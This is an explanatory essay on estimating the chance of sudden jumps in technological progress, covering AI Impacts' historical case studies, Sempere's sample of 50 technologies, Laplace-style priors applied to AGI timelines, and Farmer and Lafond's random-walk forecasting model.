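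Decisions like Brunel's do not show up in a trend beforehand, but people close to a project may still see the result coming. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, which showed that a message could cross the ocean by wire. The second took eight more years, mostly because its promoter, Cyrus West Field, struggled to raise money. An investor who knew the state of Field's finances in 1865 would have been better able to forecast the jump of 1866 than someone with a complete table of message speeds.

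### Famous inventions without a clear jump

An invention's reputation for changing the world is a poor guide to whether it produced a jump in a trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* examined the printing press, using estimates of the number of books produced in Western Europe over the previous century. On this measure, the year 1500, some sixty years after Gutenberg's invention, was 180 years ahead of the trend. But the years 900 and 1200, before the press, were 161 and 134 years ahead. Because the data points are a century apart, jumps of this size are weak evidence of a discontinuity.

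The price data are also inconclusive. The real price of books in England fell sharply after the printing press arrived, but it had also fallen sharply around 1350, perhaps because paper replaced parchment. The whole series before 1450 is based on 32 price quotations.

AI Impacts would have preferred a measure such as pages produced per worker per hour, but it found no early data for one. The printing press might well have caused a large jump in such a measure, since one author estimates that it cut the labour cost of a copy by a factor of 341. The failure to find a clear jump is therefore only weak evidence that printing progressed smoothly.

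The evidence on penicillin is more informative. Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, and AI Impacts checked four measures of its success against the disease. American syphilis deaths fell quickly, but the largest departure from the trend, a drop equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 the United States still had only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. The number of syphilis cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but never by more than four years' progress at once. That comparison uses only three years of earlier data.

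Penicillin apparently cured more patients than the older therapy with arsenic and bismuth mainly because more of them finished treatment. The older therapy cured more than 90% of those who completed it, and an early figure for penicillin is 85%. But the older therapy took about a year and had serious toxic effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it, while penicillin took about eight days. If these figures are right, the older therapy cured roughly 23% of the people who began it, and penicillin cured close to 85%.

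AI Impacts doubts that this improvement, though it looks abrupt, was a large jump relative to past progress, because treatment had recently improved just as dramatically. Before 1910 the usual remedy was mercury, which took years, killed many patients and may not have worked. It was replaced by the arsenic drug Salvarsan, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Nobody has quantified the full burden of treatment on patients, so this part of the assessment is an informed guess.

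Two of the trends concern AI. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2%. If the best rate in 2011 was between 25% and 26%, the error rate had been falling by two to three points a year, and AlexNet was about two or three years ahead of that trend.

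AlexNet could hardly have been ten years ahead on this measure, because eleven years' progress in a single year would have taken the error rate close to zero or below it. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which leave more room for improvement, and again found no ten-year jump. But every version of the test depends on a two-year trend, which is too short to establish the normal rate of progress in image recognition.

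The chess record is much stronger evidence of smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The rating never jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend. The trend was so regular that a 2008 point four years ahead of it stands out on the graph. Chess and image recognition are only two cases, though, and Grace does not draw a conclusion about AI from them.

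### Jumps and changes of slope

The printing press coincided with a clear change in the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Other trends also sped up at about the time of a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 K a year before its jump and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. The peak intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until argon flashes appeared in 1943, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Just after the first jet-propelled car appeared, the annual gain in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164.

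Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump may therefore mean that more fast progress is coming. She calls this a quick observation that nobody measured carefully, and advises checking it before relying on it.

AI Impacts' method could produce some of this link, because it keeps the old trend until two surprising records have arrived in a row. Suppose a quantity has been gaining one unit a year and starts to gain four, with a new record every five years. The first record after the change is 20 units higher, a gain that would have taken 20 years at the old rate. Because it took only five, it counts as a jump of 15 years, although the quantity rose steadily throughout. When records are far apart, as they are for books, almost any sharp acceleration will count as a jump.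 A fair test would use only trends with frequent records, or only robust jumps.

Grace took the trends that changed slope and counted how many had a jump at the same time. Someone who has just seen a jump also needs the reverse figure. Of the 20 trends with a jump of any kind, 14 (70%) had one that coincided with a sharp change of slope. The share of individual jumps that came with such a change must be lower, because those 20 trends contain 88 jumps. The two series for the Royal Navy's largest warships account for 17 of them, assuming linear or exponential growth.

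A few jumps were followed by long standstills. Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century pyramids reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The Great Eastern's record for length also stood for decades. Both were enormous single projects that few people had reason to repeat, whereas the ceramic superconductors were a new family of materials that many laboratories could explore at once. Asking which of these a jump resembles is probably more informative for a forecaster than the 70%.

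## Judging a list of technologies by reading about them

In 2020, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias in AI Impacts' 32% by starting from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were most likely not thinking about discontinuities. He took 50 technologies from it, including aviation, hearing aids, roller coasters and wind power. He read briefly about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity.

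Sempere thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He also rated each definite or possible discontinuity as big, medium or small. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020) gives a verdict for every technology and usually a reason, so the two judgements can be compared.

| Is there a discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | No size | Total |
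|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Probably not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 50 |

The 12 technologies with big jumps are aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. They make up 24% of the list, and Sempere used that share as a first estimate of the chance that a technology makes a big jump at some point in its history. Even if every verdict were right, a random sample of 50 technologies would give a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

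Sempere then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large robust jumps, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8%. He thought the test was too strict because it also excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

Sempere's "third" is only a guess, and AI Impacts' own results would support different fractions. Of the 63 events in AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), ten pass, or 16%. Applied to his 12 technologies, that share gives about two, or 4% of the list. But of the 20 trends in which AI Impacts found any jump, 12 (60%) had one that passed, which would give about seven technologies, or 14% of the list. The higher share is perhaps the better guide, since a technology's history, like a trend, can contain several jumps.

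### What the method gains and loses

The main advantage is that technologies such as roller coasters and hearing aids are on the list without anyone having suspected a jump in them. The share of the 50 technologies that show a jump is therefore an estimate of how common jumps are. Sempere also didn't need numerical records, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts would have had to drop for lack of data. He presented this as a protection against Goodhart's law.

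However, this method relies entirely on one person's impressions. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. His notes suggest that he may also have missed some, which is easy to do in an unfamiliar field. He describes chromatography and bladed weapons as "pretty unknown to me" and calls his sense of the oscilloscope's progress particularly thin. He gave all three a "probably not", although he added that any of several advances in oscilloscopes could have been a jump.

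The sizes are even vaguer. The database lists the jump in glass as medium and reports that a bottle-making machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of a gross of bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. It lists the automobile's jump as big because of the speed of Ford's production, but gives no figure. Because Sempere did not define the categories, another reader could easily reverse the two ratings.

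Some entries also overlap. The database dates the first big jump in radio to 1957, when transistors made radios much cheaper, and gives the transistor a big jump of its own in the same year. It counts these as two cases, though they are arguably one event. For nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR, the database puts the jump at the beginning of the technology, so there is no earlier trend in the technology to compare it with. It is a jump only relative to older ways of doing the same job, such as chemical explosives in the case of nuclear weapons.

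Sempere thought Wikipedia's editors might also be biased towards the English-speaking world and whatever comes to mind easily. In his note on wind power, he mentions a bias against old technologies from outside Europe, whose descriptions are unclear. Eleven of his 12 big jumps date from 1850 or later. Big jumps may have been rarer before then, but a reader would also have little chance of finding one in an unclear paragraph about a medieval windmill.

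### The reply from AI Impacts

Someone who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation replied that the 8% seemed reasonable but might be too high. They described the investigation as a series of stages, starting with all technologies, from which people suggested some as possible discontinuities. A brief look narrowed these to the strong candidates. Data then narrowed the candidates to jumps of more than ten years, and finally to large, robust ones.

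On this account, the 32% is the share of strong candidates that survived to the end, while Sempere had estimated roughly the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates. If 24% of technologies are strong candidates and 32% of those survive, about 7.7% of all technologies survive, which is close to Sempere's 8%. The match is partly luck, since he guessed his figure of one third and AI Impacts counted trends rather than technologies.

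The two projects had eight cases in common. Sempere called seven of them big and the eighth a possible medium jump. AI Impacts confirmed three, all large and robust. Without the possible medium jump, the confirmation rate is 3 of 7, or about 43%, which would raise the product to 10%.

However, AI Impacts had picked these seven of Sempere's 12 because they looked discontinuous, so the other five could pass at a lower rate. The total would be between 3 of 50 (6%), if none of the five passed, and 8 of 50 (16%), if all of them did. This range assumes that no technology outside the 12 would pass. A failure also doesn't always mean that there was no jump. The records of printing, for example, are inconclusive.

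Sempere answered that eight cases are very few. If the true rate were 32%, exactly three of eight cases would be confirmed 27% of the time and exactly two 28% of the time, so he took the result as a sign that he was roughly right. The sign is weak, because three out of eight would also occur 12% of the time if the true rate were 60%, and 8% of the time if it were 15%.

### Broad fields and narrow products

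The same reply raised a harder problem, which is that Sempere's list mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms. A field includes many technologies, so it may well contain a jump even if jumps are rare. If each narrow technology had a 5% chance of ever making a jump, a field of ten independent technologies would have a 40% chance of containing at least one. A forecaster who applied the rate for such fields to a single product would overestimate its chance of a jump by a factor of eight.

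The writer thought AI might be better compared with the broad fields, which would make the higher rate about right. But many jumps within a broad field don't matter much for safety. For instance, a jump in diagnosing cancer doesn't seem worrying, though one in predicting geopolitics does.

Sempere pointed out that a field's breadth could make a discontinuity more or less likely. A broad field has more places where a jump can happen, and it may attract more talent and money. But each jump moves the whole field less, and improving aviation by 1% may be harder than improving candles by 1%. He then used his intuition to help sort his 50 technologies by whether they had more than one broad subcategory.

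| | Number | Big | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 21 | 5 (24%) | 6 (29%) | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| Narrow | 29 | 7 (24%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (28%) | 11 (38%) |

Big jumps are equally common in broad and narrow fields. Medium ones are more common in broad fields, which Sempere accepted as somewhat consistent with the objection. Sempere (2020) recorded the sizes in *Added techprior database* five days before the sorted table appeared, so he did not choose them to make the two groups match. But he knew the sizes when he decided which fields were broad, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, he classed candle making as narrow, although he described it in a note as almost as general as "burning things to produce light".

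The groups are too small for the matching percentages to rule out a moderate difference. The standard error of the gap between them is about 12 points, so a true gap of 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed. But the figures count against the simplest form of the objection. If a broad field were five narrow technologies, each with a 24% chance of a big jump, about 75% of broad fields, or 16 of the 21, should contain one. Sempere found five such fields. He probably judged each field by its overall progress and did not search all of it for jumps. If so, his 24% for broad fields is not the chance of a jump somewhere inside them.

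### A second opinion on the big jumps

In a later online discussion, another participant went through the 12 big cases one by one. The participant could see Sempere's verdicts, admitted to knowing very little about most of the fields, and mainly wanted to know which cases were relevant to AI, so this was not an independent rating. It still shows where a second judge would disagree.

The participant readily accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing, and thought rockets and aluminium probably belonged too. Aviation and PCR seemed to have let people do something they couldn't do before. The participant found it hard to say what had jumped in the case of petroleum. The amount people use will jump whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, so the useful question would be whether heating a home or travelling a long distance suddenly became easier. Radar seemed to have progressed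 more because people put more effort into it, and radio looked like a series of fast innovations.

The transistor entry fared worst. Sempere meant the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made integrated circuits possible. The participant objected that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the existing type and took decades of further work to show their advantages. Someone else added that the number of computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959. Sempere's case for the MOSFET rested on miniaturisation, so the two sides were partly judging different quantities.

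Two judges can also agree for different reasons, and a table of verdicts would show only that both said "yes". Sempere gave cryptography a medium jump, plausibly at the invention of the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once. Another reader placed the jump in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can monitor.

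### How to do it better

Sempere suggested pooling many people's assessments, as an earlier project had done to check the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The AI Impacts contributor liked the idea of several people doing similar investigations to see whether their results converge, and suggested spot checks. No study of technological jumps since then seems to have used both multiple assessors and spot checks, though the procedure is fairly simple.

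The method starts with a list that somebody made for another purpose, as Sempere's did. The organiser decides whether the unit is a field or a product, merges overlapping entries, removes those that cannot have a jump, and draws a random sample. Sempere's 50 technologies include perpetual motion machines, none of which work, and nanotechnology, which he described as not having started. Larger samples improve the estimate slowly, and halving the width of the 14% to 37% interval would take about 200 technologies. A random sample represents only the list it was drawn from, and technologies with eventful histories are probably more likely to have a history article.

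The criteria should be set before anyone reads about the cases. A usable criterion might be whether one advance brought, within five years, as much improvement in something users already cared about as the previous hundred years had brought. This roughly matches AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump, and a judge can often apply it without a full data series. Judges should compare a new technology with older ways of doing the same job. They should name the advance, its date and what improved, so that the two answers on cryptography would count as different. They also need a "cannot tell" option, or unfamiliar fields will be classed as having no jump, as chromatography was.

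It would be useful to record how hard people had been trying to improve each technology before any jump. The participant who reviewed the big cases thought jumps were less surprising where few people had been working on an improvement, as with early car production. If that is right, a forecaster needs a separate rate of jumps for heavily researched technologies.

At least two judges then rate every technology without seeing each other's answers. At least one of them should have no interest in jumps, because a shared bias will not average out. Suppose one judge finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, the other finds them in 10, and 7 technologies are on both lists. They also agree that 35 technologies have none, so they match on 42 of 50, or 84%.

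That sounds better than it is. Judges who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would match about 66% of the time, simply because most of their verdicts are "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these judges agree only moderately. The estimate of how common big jumps are is therefore imprecise, at 14% if both judges must agree and 30% if one is enough. Discussing the eight disputed cases may show that the criteria are unclear. If the judges reword the criteria, they should test the new wording on technologies they haven't judged yet, since they already know each other's views on the old ones.

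Finally, someone checks a random subsample against data, including technologies that the judges thought had no jump. The comparison with AI Impacts could not find missed jumps, because the eight shared cases included none of Sempere's 18 "probably nots". Suppose an audit covers 6 of 12 supposed big jumps and confirms 3, and covers 10 of the other 38 technologies and finds 1 that the judges missed. This implies about 6 real jumps among the 12 and about 4 among the 38. The estimate is then 10 of 50, or 20%, whereas an audit of only the supposed jumps would have given 12%.

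One missed jump in ten is very weak evidence, so most of the audit's effort should probably go to the larger group. Cases without enough data to decide should stay in the results as undecided, because counting them as failures would bring back the preference for well-documented technologies that Sempere was trying to avoid.

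## Turning counts into a probability for a given period

Of the 50 technologies on Sempere's list, 12 had a big jump, and perhaps 4 had a jump that would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. To use these counts, a forecaster has to estimate how far the true share might be from 12 or 4 in 50, and how much of the risk falls in the forecast period. There is a textbook method for the first estimate, but the second is much harder because it can change a hundredfold depending on the unit the forecaster uses to count opportunities for a jump.

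### A range for the share

Let p be the unknown share of technologies that ever make a big jump. Before looking at the list, a forecaster spreads her belief over all values of p between 0 and 1. The beta distribution is convenient for this. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are adjustable and act as the numbers of jumps and non-jumps she imagines having already seen. A common neutral start is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the weight of one imaginary technology, split equally between jump and non-jump.

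If the true share is p, the probability of finding 12 jumps and 38 non-jumps is proportional to p^12 × (1−p)^38. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting belief, so the exponents add up and the result is another beta distribution, Beta(12.5, 38.5). For k jumps in n cases, the rule is:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The mean for 12 of 50 is 12.5 ÷ 51, or about 25%, and 95% of the distribution lies between 14% and 37%, the same interval as before. For 4 of 50, the mean is 4.5 ÷ 51, or about 9%, with an interval from 3% to 18%. The starting belief hardly matters with fifty cases, since a flat start, Beta(1, 1), gives means of 25% and just under 10%.

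The mean is also the chance that one more technology from the same kind of list has a jump. For several more technologies, the forecaster has to allow for her uncertainty about p, which she can do with the beta-binomial distribution. The chance that none of five new technologies has a big jump is 38.5/51 × 39.5/52 × 40.5/53 × 41.5/54 × 42.5/55, or 26%. Treating p as exactly 24.5% would give slightly less, because it ignores the possibility that p is lower, which would make a jump less likely for all five technologies.

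These intervals account only for sampling error. The 4 in 50 also depends on a guess about how many would pass the stricter test. If that number could be anywhere from two to eight, the interval widens from 3–18% to about 1–28%.

### From a share to a yearly rate

A 25% chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history is little help in estimating the chance of one in the next decade. Sempere therefore calculated the time from each technology's first mention to its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a probability of about 0.1% a year. He thought this rate was too low for modern times, because technologies such as aluminium and aviation have histories going back millennia, and his database has no big jump between printing in 1450 and petroleum in 1850.

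He then left out printing and measured each wait from 1750, or from the technology's own beginning if that came later. The eleven remaining waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. They average 88 years, which suggests a hazard rate of about 1.1% a year. Some of these waits depend on the choice of 1750. Petroleum's 100 years, for instance, is the time from 1750 to 1850.

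The larger problem is that the 1.1% comes only from technologies that did have a big jump. It is like estimating how long light bulbs last from the ones that have already burnt out. The other 38 technologies also spent years in which a jump could have happened and didn't, and those years belong in the calculation:

rate = number of first jumps ÷ total years spent waiting, including the waits that never ended

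Nobody has added up the waits of the 38, but suppose they average 150 years. They then add 5,700 years to the 969 years of the eleven. Eleven jumps in about 6,670 years is a rate of 0.16% a year, a seventh of the uncorrected rate, and the chance of a jump in ten years falls from 11% to 1.6%. If the average wait of the 38 were 100 years, the rate would be 0.23%, and at 250 years it would be 0.11%. The small number of jumps adds a similar amount of uncertainty, since eleven jumps are compatible with a rate from roughly 0.1% to 0.3%.

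Sempere allowed for technologies without a jump in another way. He put the chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump at about 10%, and the yearly rate for those that do at about 1%, then multiplied the two to get 0.1% a year. This is right for a new technology but too high for an old one that has never jumped. Suppose that 10% of technologies can jump, with a 1% chance each year, and the rest never do. About half of those that can jump will have done so within 70 years. Among the technologies that haven't jumped by then, the share that can falls from 10% to about 5%, and the yearly rate falls to about 0.05%.

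Whether a long quiet period should lower the estimate this much depends on how much technologies differ from one another. If they all share one constant rate, quiet years only improve the estimate of that rate. Sempere also mentioned a possible minimum wait after an invention, or possibly separate rates for the inventor's generation and later ones. Eleven waits are far too few to choose among these possibilities.

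### Calendar years or records?

AI Impacts' two rates for large robust jumps, 0.1% a year and 1.4% per new data point, give similar forecasts for trends in which new records are rare, but different ones for AI, where new records are common.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. That is about seven new records a year. If each has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.986^7, or about 9%. Using the rate per calendar year instead gives a chance of 0.1%.

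| Basis of the estimate | Chance in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average rate per trend | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Sempere's waits, with the 38 other technologies | 0.16% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Sempere's waits, technologies with a jump only | 1.1% | 3% | 11% |
| AI Impacts, per record, at seven records a year | 9% | 26% | 63% |

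The first two rows and the last come from the same investigation. Moving from years to records changes the forecast more than any plausible correction to that investigation's data would.

The argument for counting records is that each one is an opportunity for a jump, and a busy field has more of them. A year of AI research in 2026 contains far more attempts at improvement than a year of pyramid building. But the number of records also depends on how developers divide their progress into releases. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Counting records therefore gives about a 1.4% chance of a jump in that year, rising to 9% by 2025. Progress on the index roughly doubled in speed over this period, which hardly justifies such a large increase in risk. If every developer split each release into two smaller ones, the estimate would almost double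 without any change in the research.

The size of the jump also has to be converted before the 1.4% is applied to AI. AI Impacts' two rates together imply that a typical trend had a new record about every 14 years (1.4% ÷ 0.1%), though this is rough because both rates are averages over very different trends. A 100-year jump was therefore equal to about seven ordinary gaps between records. On the ECI, seven gaps between records come to about one year. The 1.4% should therefore be applied to AI as the chance of being about a year ahead of the trend, rather than a century ahead, which would mean a gain of some 1,400 points on the ECI.

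Records in AI support this reading. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, modelled the sizes of 967 successive improvements to records on 254 machine-learning benchmarks. In their fitted model, the natural logarithm of an improvement's size has a standard deviation of about 1.08 around its expected value. An improvement ten times the typical size is 2.3 higher on this scale, or 2.1 standard deviations, and should occur about once in sixty records. That is close to AI Impacts' 1.4%, but on an index with seven records a year such an improvement would be worth something like a year's progress. The one-in-sixty figure also depends on very large improvements following the same bell curve as ordinary ones, and Erdil and Sevilla conclude only that sudden large improvements are unlikely and cannot be ruled out.

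The rate of 0.001 per calendar year, by contrast, is probably too low for a field with tens of thousands of researchers, because it comes largely from periods in which few people were working on the trend. It also describes jumps of at least a century, and there is little reason to expect so low a rate for a lead of one or two years on a fast-moving index. The yearly rate is still the safer starting point, because developers cannot change it by altering their release schedules, but a forecaster should expect to raise it. Research effort would be the most natural unit, but nobody has recalculated the historical rates of jumps on that basis.

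### When the event has never happened

When an event has never happened, the count alone doesn't give a useful probability. The traditional solution is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2). This is the earlier beta calculation with a uniform prior.

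In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied the rule to the arrival of AGI. AGI could arrive with or without a jump, but the method works for any event that has not yet occurred. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, to 2020. The chance of success in the following year was then 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%.

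Davidson thought 20% was too high. The rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of developing AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The probability for the first decade also depends on the length of a trial, ranging from 83% for two-year trials to 99% for one-month trials.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrated the second problem with a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Someone who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while someone who treats it as ten trials gets 52%. Their solution is to let events arrive at an unknown rate in continuous time, with a starting belief about the rate that is the same whether one measures time in days or in years. If S events happened in a fixed period of T years, then:

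chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

For the earthquakes, this gives 50%. For the eleven jumps in 6,670 years, it gives a 1.8% chance of a jump in the next decade, close to the earlier 1.6%. But for AGI the answer is still 20%, because the formula, like Laplace's, includes one imaginary success. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

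Davidson's remedy was to choose the probability of success in the first trial himself, using history and common sense. If that probability is 1 in N and he keeps one imaginary success, then after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

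The 1 in 300 comes from several reference classes. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he put the chance of success within a century at 25%, which corresponds to about 1 in 300 for the first year. He derived less than 1 in 130 from the historical frequency of inventions that transformed work and society, and 1 in 170 from mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but are probably the least relevant. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

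The start date matters less than one might expect, unless it is extreme. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the count should begin when the event becomes significantly more likely. For a building's collapse, that means starting when the building is built. With a first guess of 1 in 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises Davidson's figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%. With a first guess of 1 in 50, the same change raises it from 12% to 19%, because years of failure lower an optimistic first guess more.

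If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, the estimate falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. But this treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the estimate rose to 3.1%. The same kind of weighting would be useful for AI Impacts' yearly rates, which include thousands of ancient years.

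Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. By his preferred measure, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so more trials fit into each calendar year.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
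|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the rise to 15% comes from a later start date, which Davidson gave half the weight in that calculation. His overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. Davidson's defence is that trials are a way of spreading belief over the total time or effort AGI might take, so they need not exist. One can check whether the result looks reasonable, for instance by asking how likely success was within the first century. This answers the objection that trials are not clear-cut,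 but the first-trial probability is still mostly a judgement.

By design, the method also leaves out how close a field seems to be to its goal. Six more years of failure would lower the 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 to 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, whatever AI systems learned to do in that time. This is acceptable for a prior, provided the forecaster adds the missing evidence afterwards.

The same formula applies to the model question about the ECI, which asks whether any model will be two years ahead of the trend within a three-year period. No model came close between September 2024 and June 2026, so there have been roughly two yearly trials without success. If the first-year probability is 1 in N, the chance for three years is then 3 ÷ (N + 4). A first-year probability of 1 in 1,000, as in AI Impacts' yearly rate, gives 0.3%. 1 in 100 gives 3%, and 1 in 10, close to the rate per record, gives 21%. Laplace's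 rule would give 50%.

Davidson dealt with such disagreements by giving each version a weight and then adjusting the weights according to how well each version had predicted the failures so far. With equal weights on 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the average for the ECI question is about 7%, and the highest rate accounts for more than four-fifths of it. A forecaster who doubts the rate per record and gives it a tenth of the weight instead of a third gets 3%. After two years without a jump, the weight of the highest rate falls only from 33% to 29%, which is too small a change to settle which forecaster is right.

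## Reading the chance of a jump from the scatter of a trend

Historical counts draw on many technologies, but a technology's own record also provides evidence about the chance of a jump. Every technology runs ahead of its trend in some years and behind it in others, and the spread of these deviations shows how far ahead it can get by ordinary chance.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this spread into probabilities and tested the result on 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. They used the natural logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. In their model, called a random walk with drift, each year's value follows from the last:

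log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change. For solar modules it is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. The shock is a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation K, which is 0.15 for solar modules.

Shocks are permanent in this model. If a lucky year leaves the price 15% below the trend, the next forecast starts from that lower price. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the log costs would expect the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

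To forecast h years ahead, they multiply the average of the last m yearly changes by h and add it to the latest log cost. The expected squared error is then:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, grows because a new shock arrives every year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which is added again each year. A longer record reduces only the second term. For a forecast ten years ahead, increasing the record from 5 past changes to 33 lowers the bracket from 30 to 13, which makes the typical miss about a third smaller.

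K also has to come from the same short record, so Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails when there are few data points.

### How well the formula predicted past errors

For each past year in their data, Farmer and Lafond used the five previous yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts. About a fifth of them are for American milk because its record covers 79 years, but weighting every technology equally made no important difference to the results.

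The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good years tend to follow good years. They added a number, θ, for the share of each year's shock that carries over into the next year's change:

error variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors match the actual ones at almost every horizon. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it gave this match, so the match in the size of the errors supports the model less than the match in how they grow with the horizon. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, which the tests reject. The records are too short to measure θ well for any one technology.

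### From an error to a probability

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The expected fall in log cost was 0.10 a year, or 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03. A 2030 price at or above the 2013 price would be 1.65 standard deviations worse than expected, an outcome with a probability of about 5%.

The same calculation works for unexpectedly fast progress. Ten years of progress is 1.0 on the log scale, so a price ten years ahead of the trend has a logarithm 1.0 below the forecast. One year after 2013, the standard deviation is 0.15, so this gap is 6.6 standard deviations. After ten years, the standard deviation is 0.73, and the same gap is only 1.4 standard deviations.

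| Lead over the trend | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 years | 9% | 34% | 39% |
| At least 5 years | 0.05% | 14% | 25% |
| At least 10 years | 1 in 40 billion | 2% | 8% |

The 8% in the last column is almost entirely the chance of getting ahead gradually. Solar modules could get ten years ahead over a decade through a run of good years, or because the true drift was steeper than the estimate, and neither would be a discontinuity. The first column is much closer to the chance of a jump, since solar modules would have to gain the whole lead within a year.

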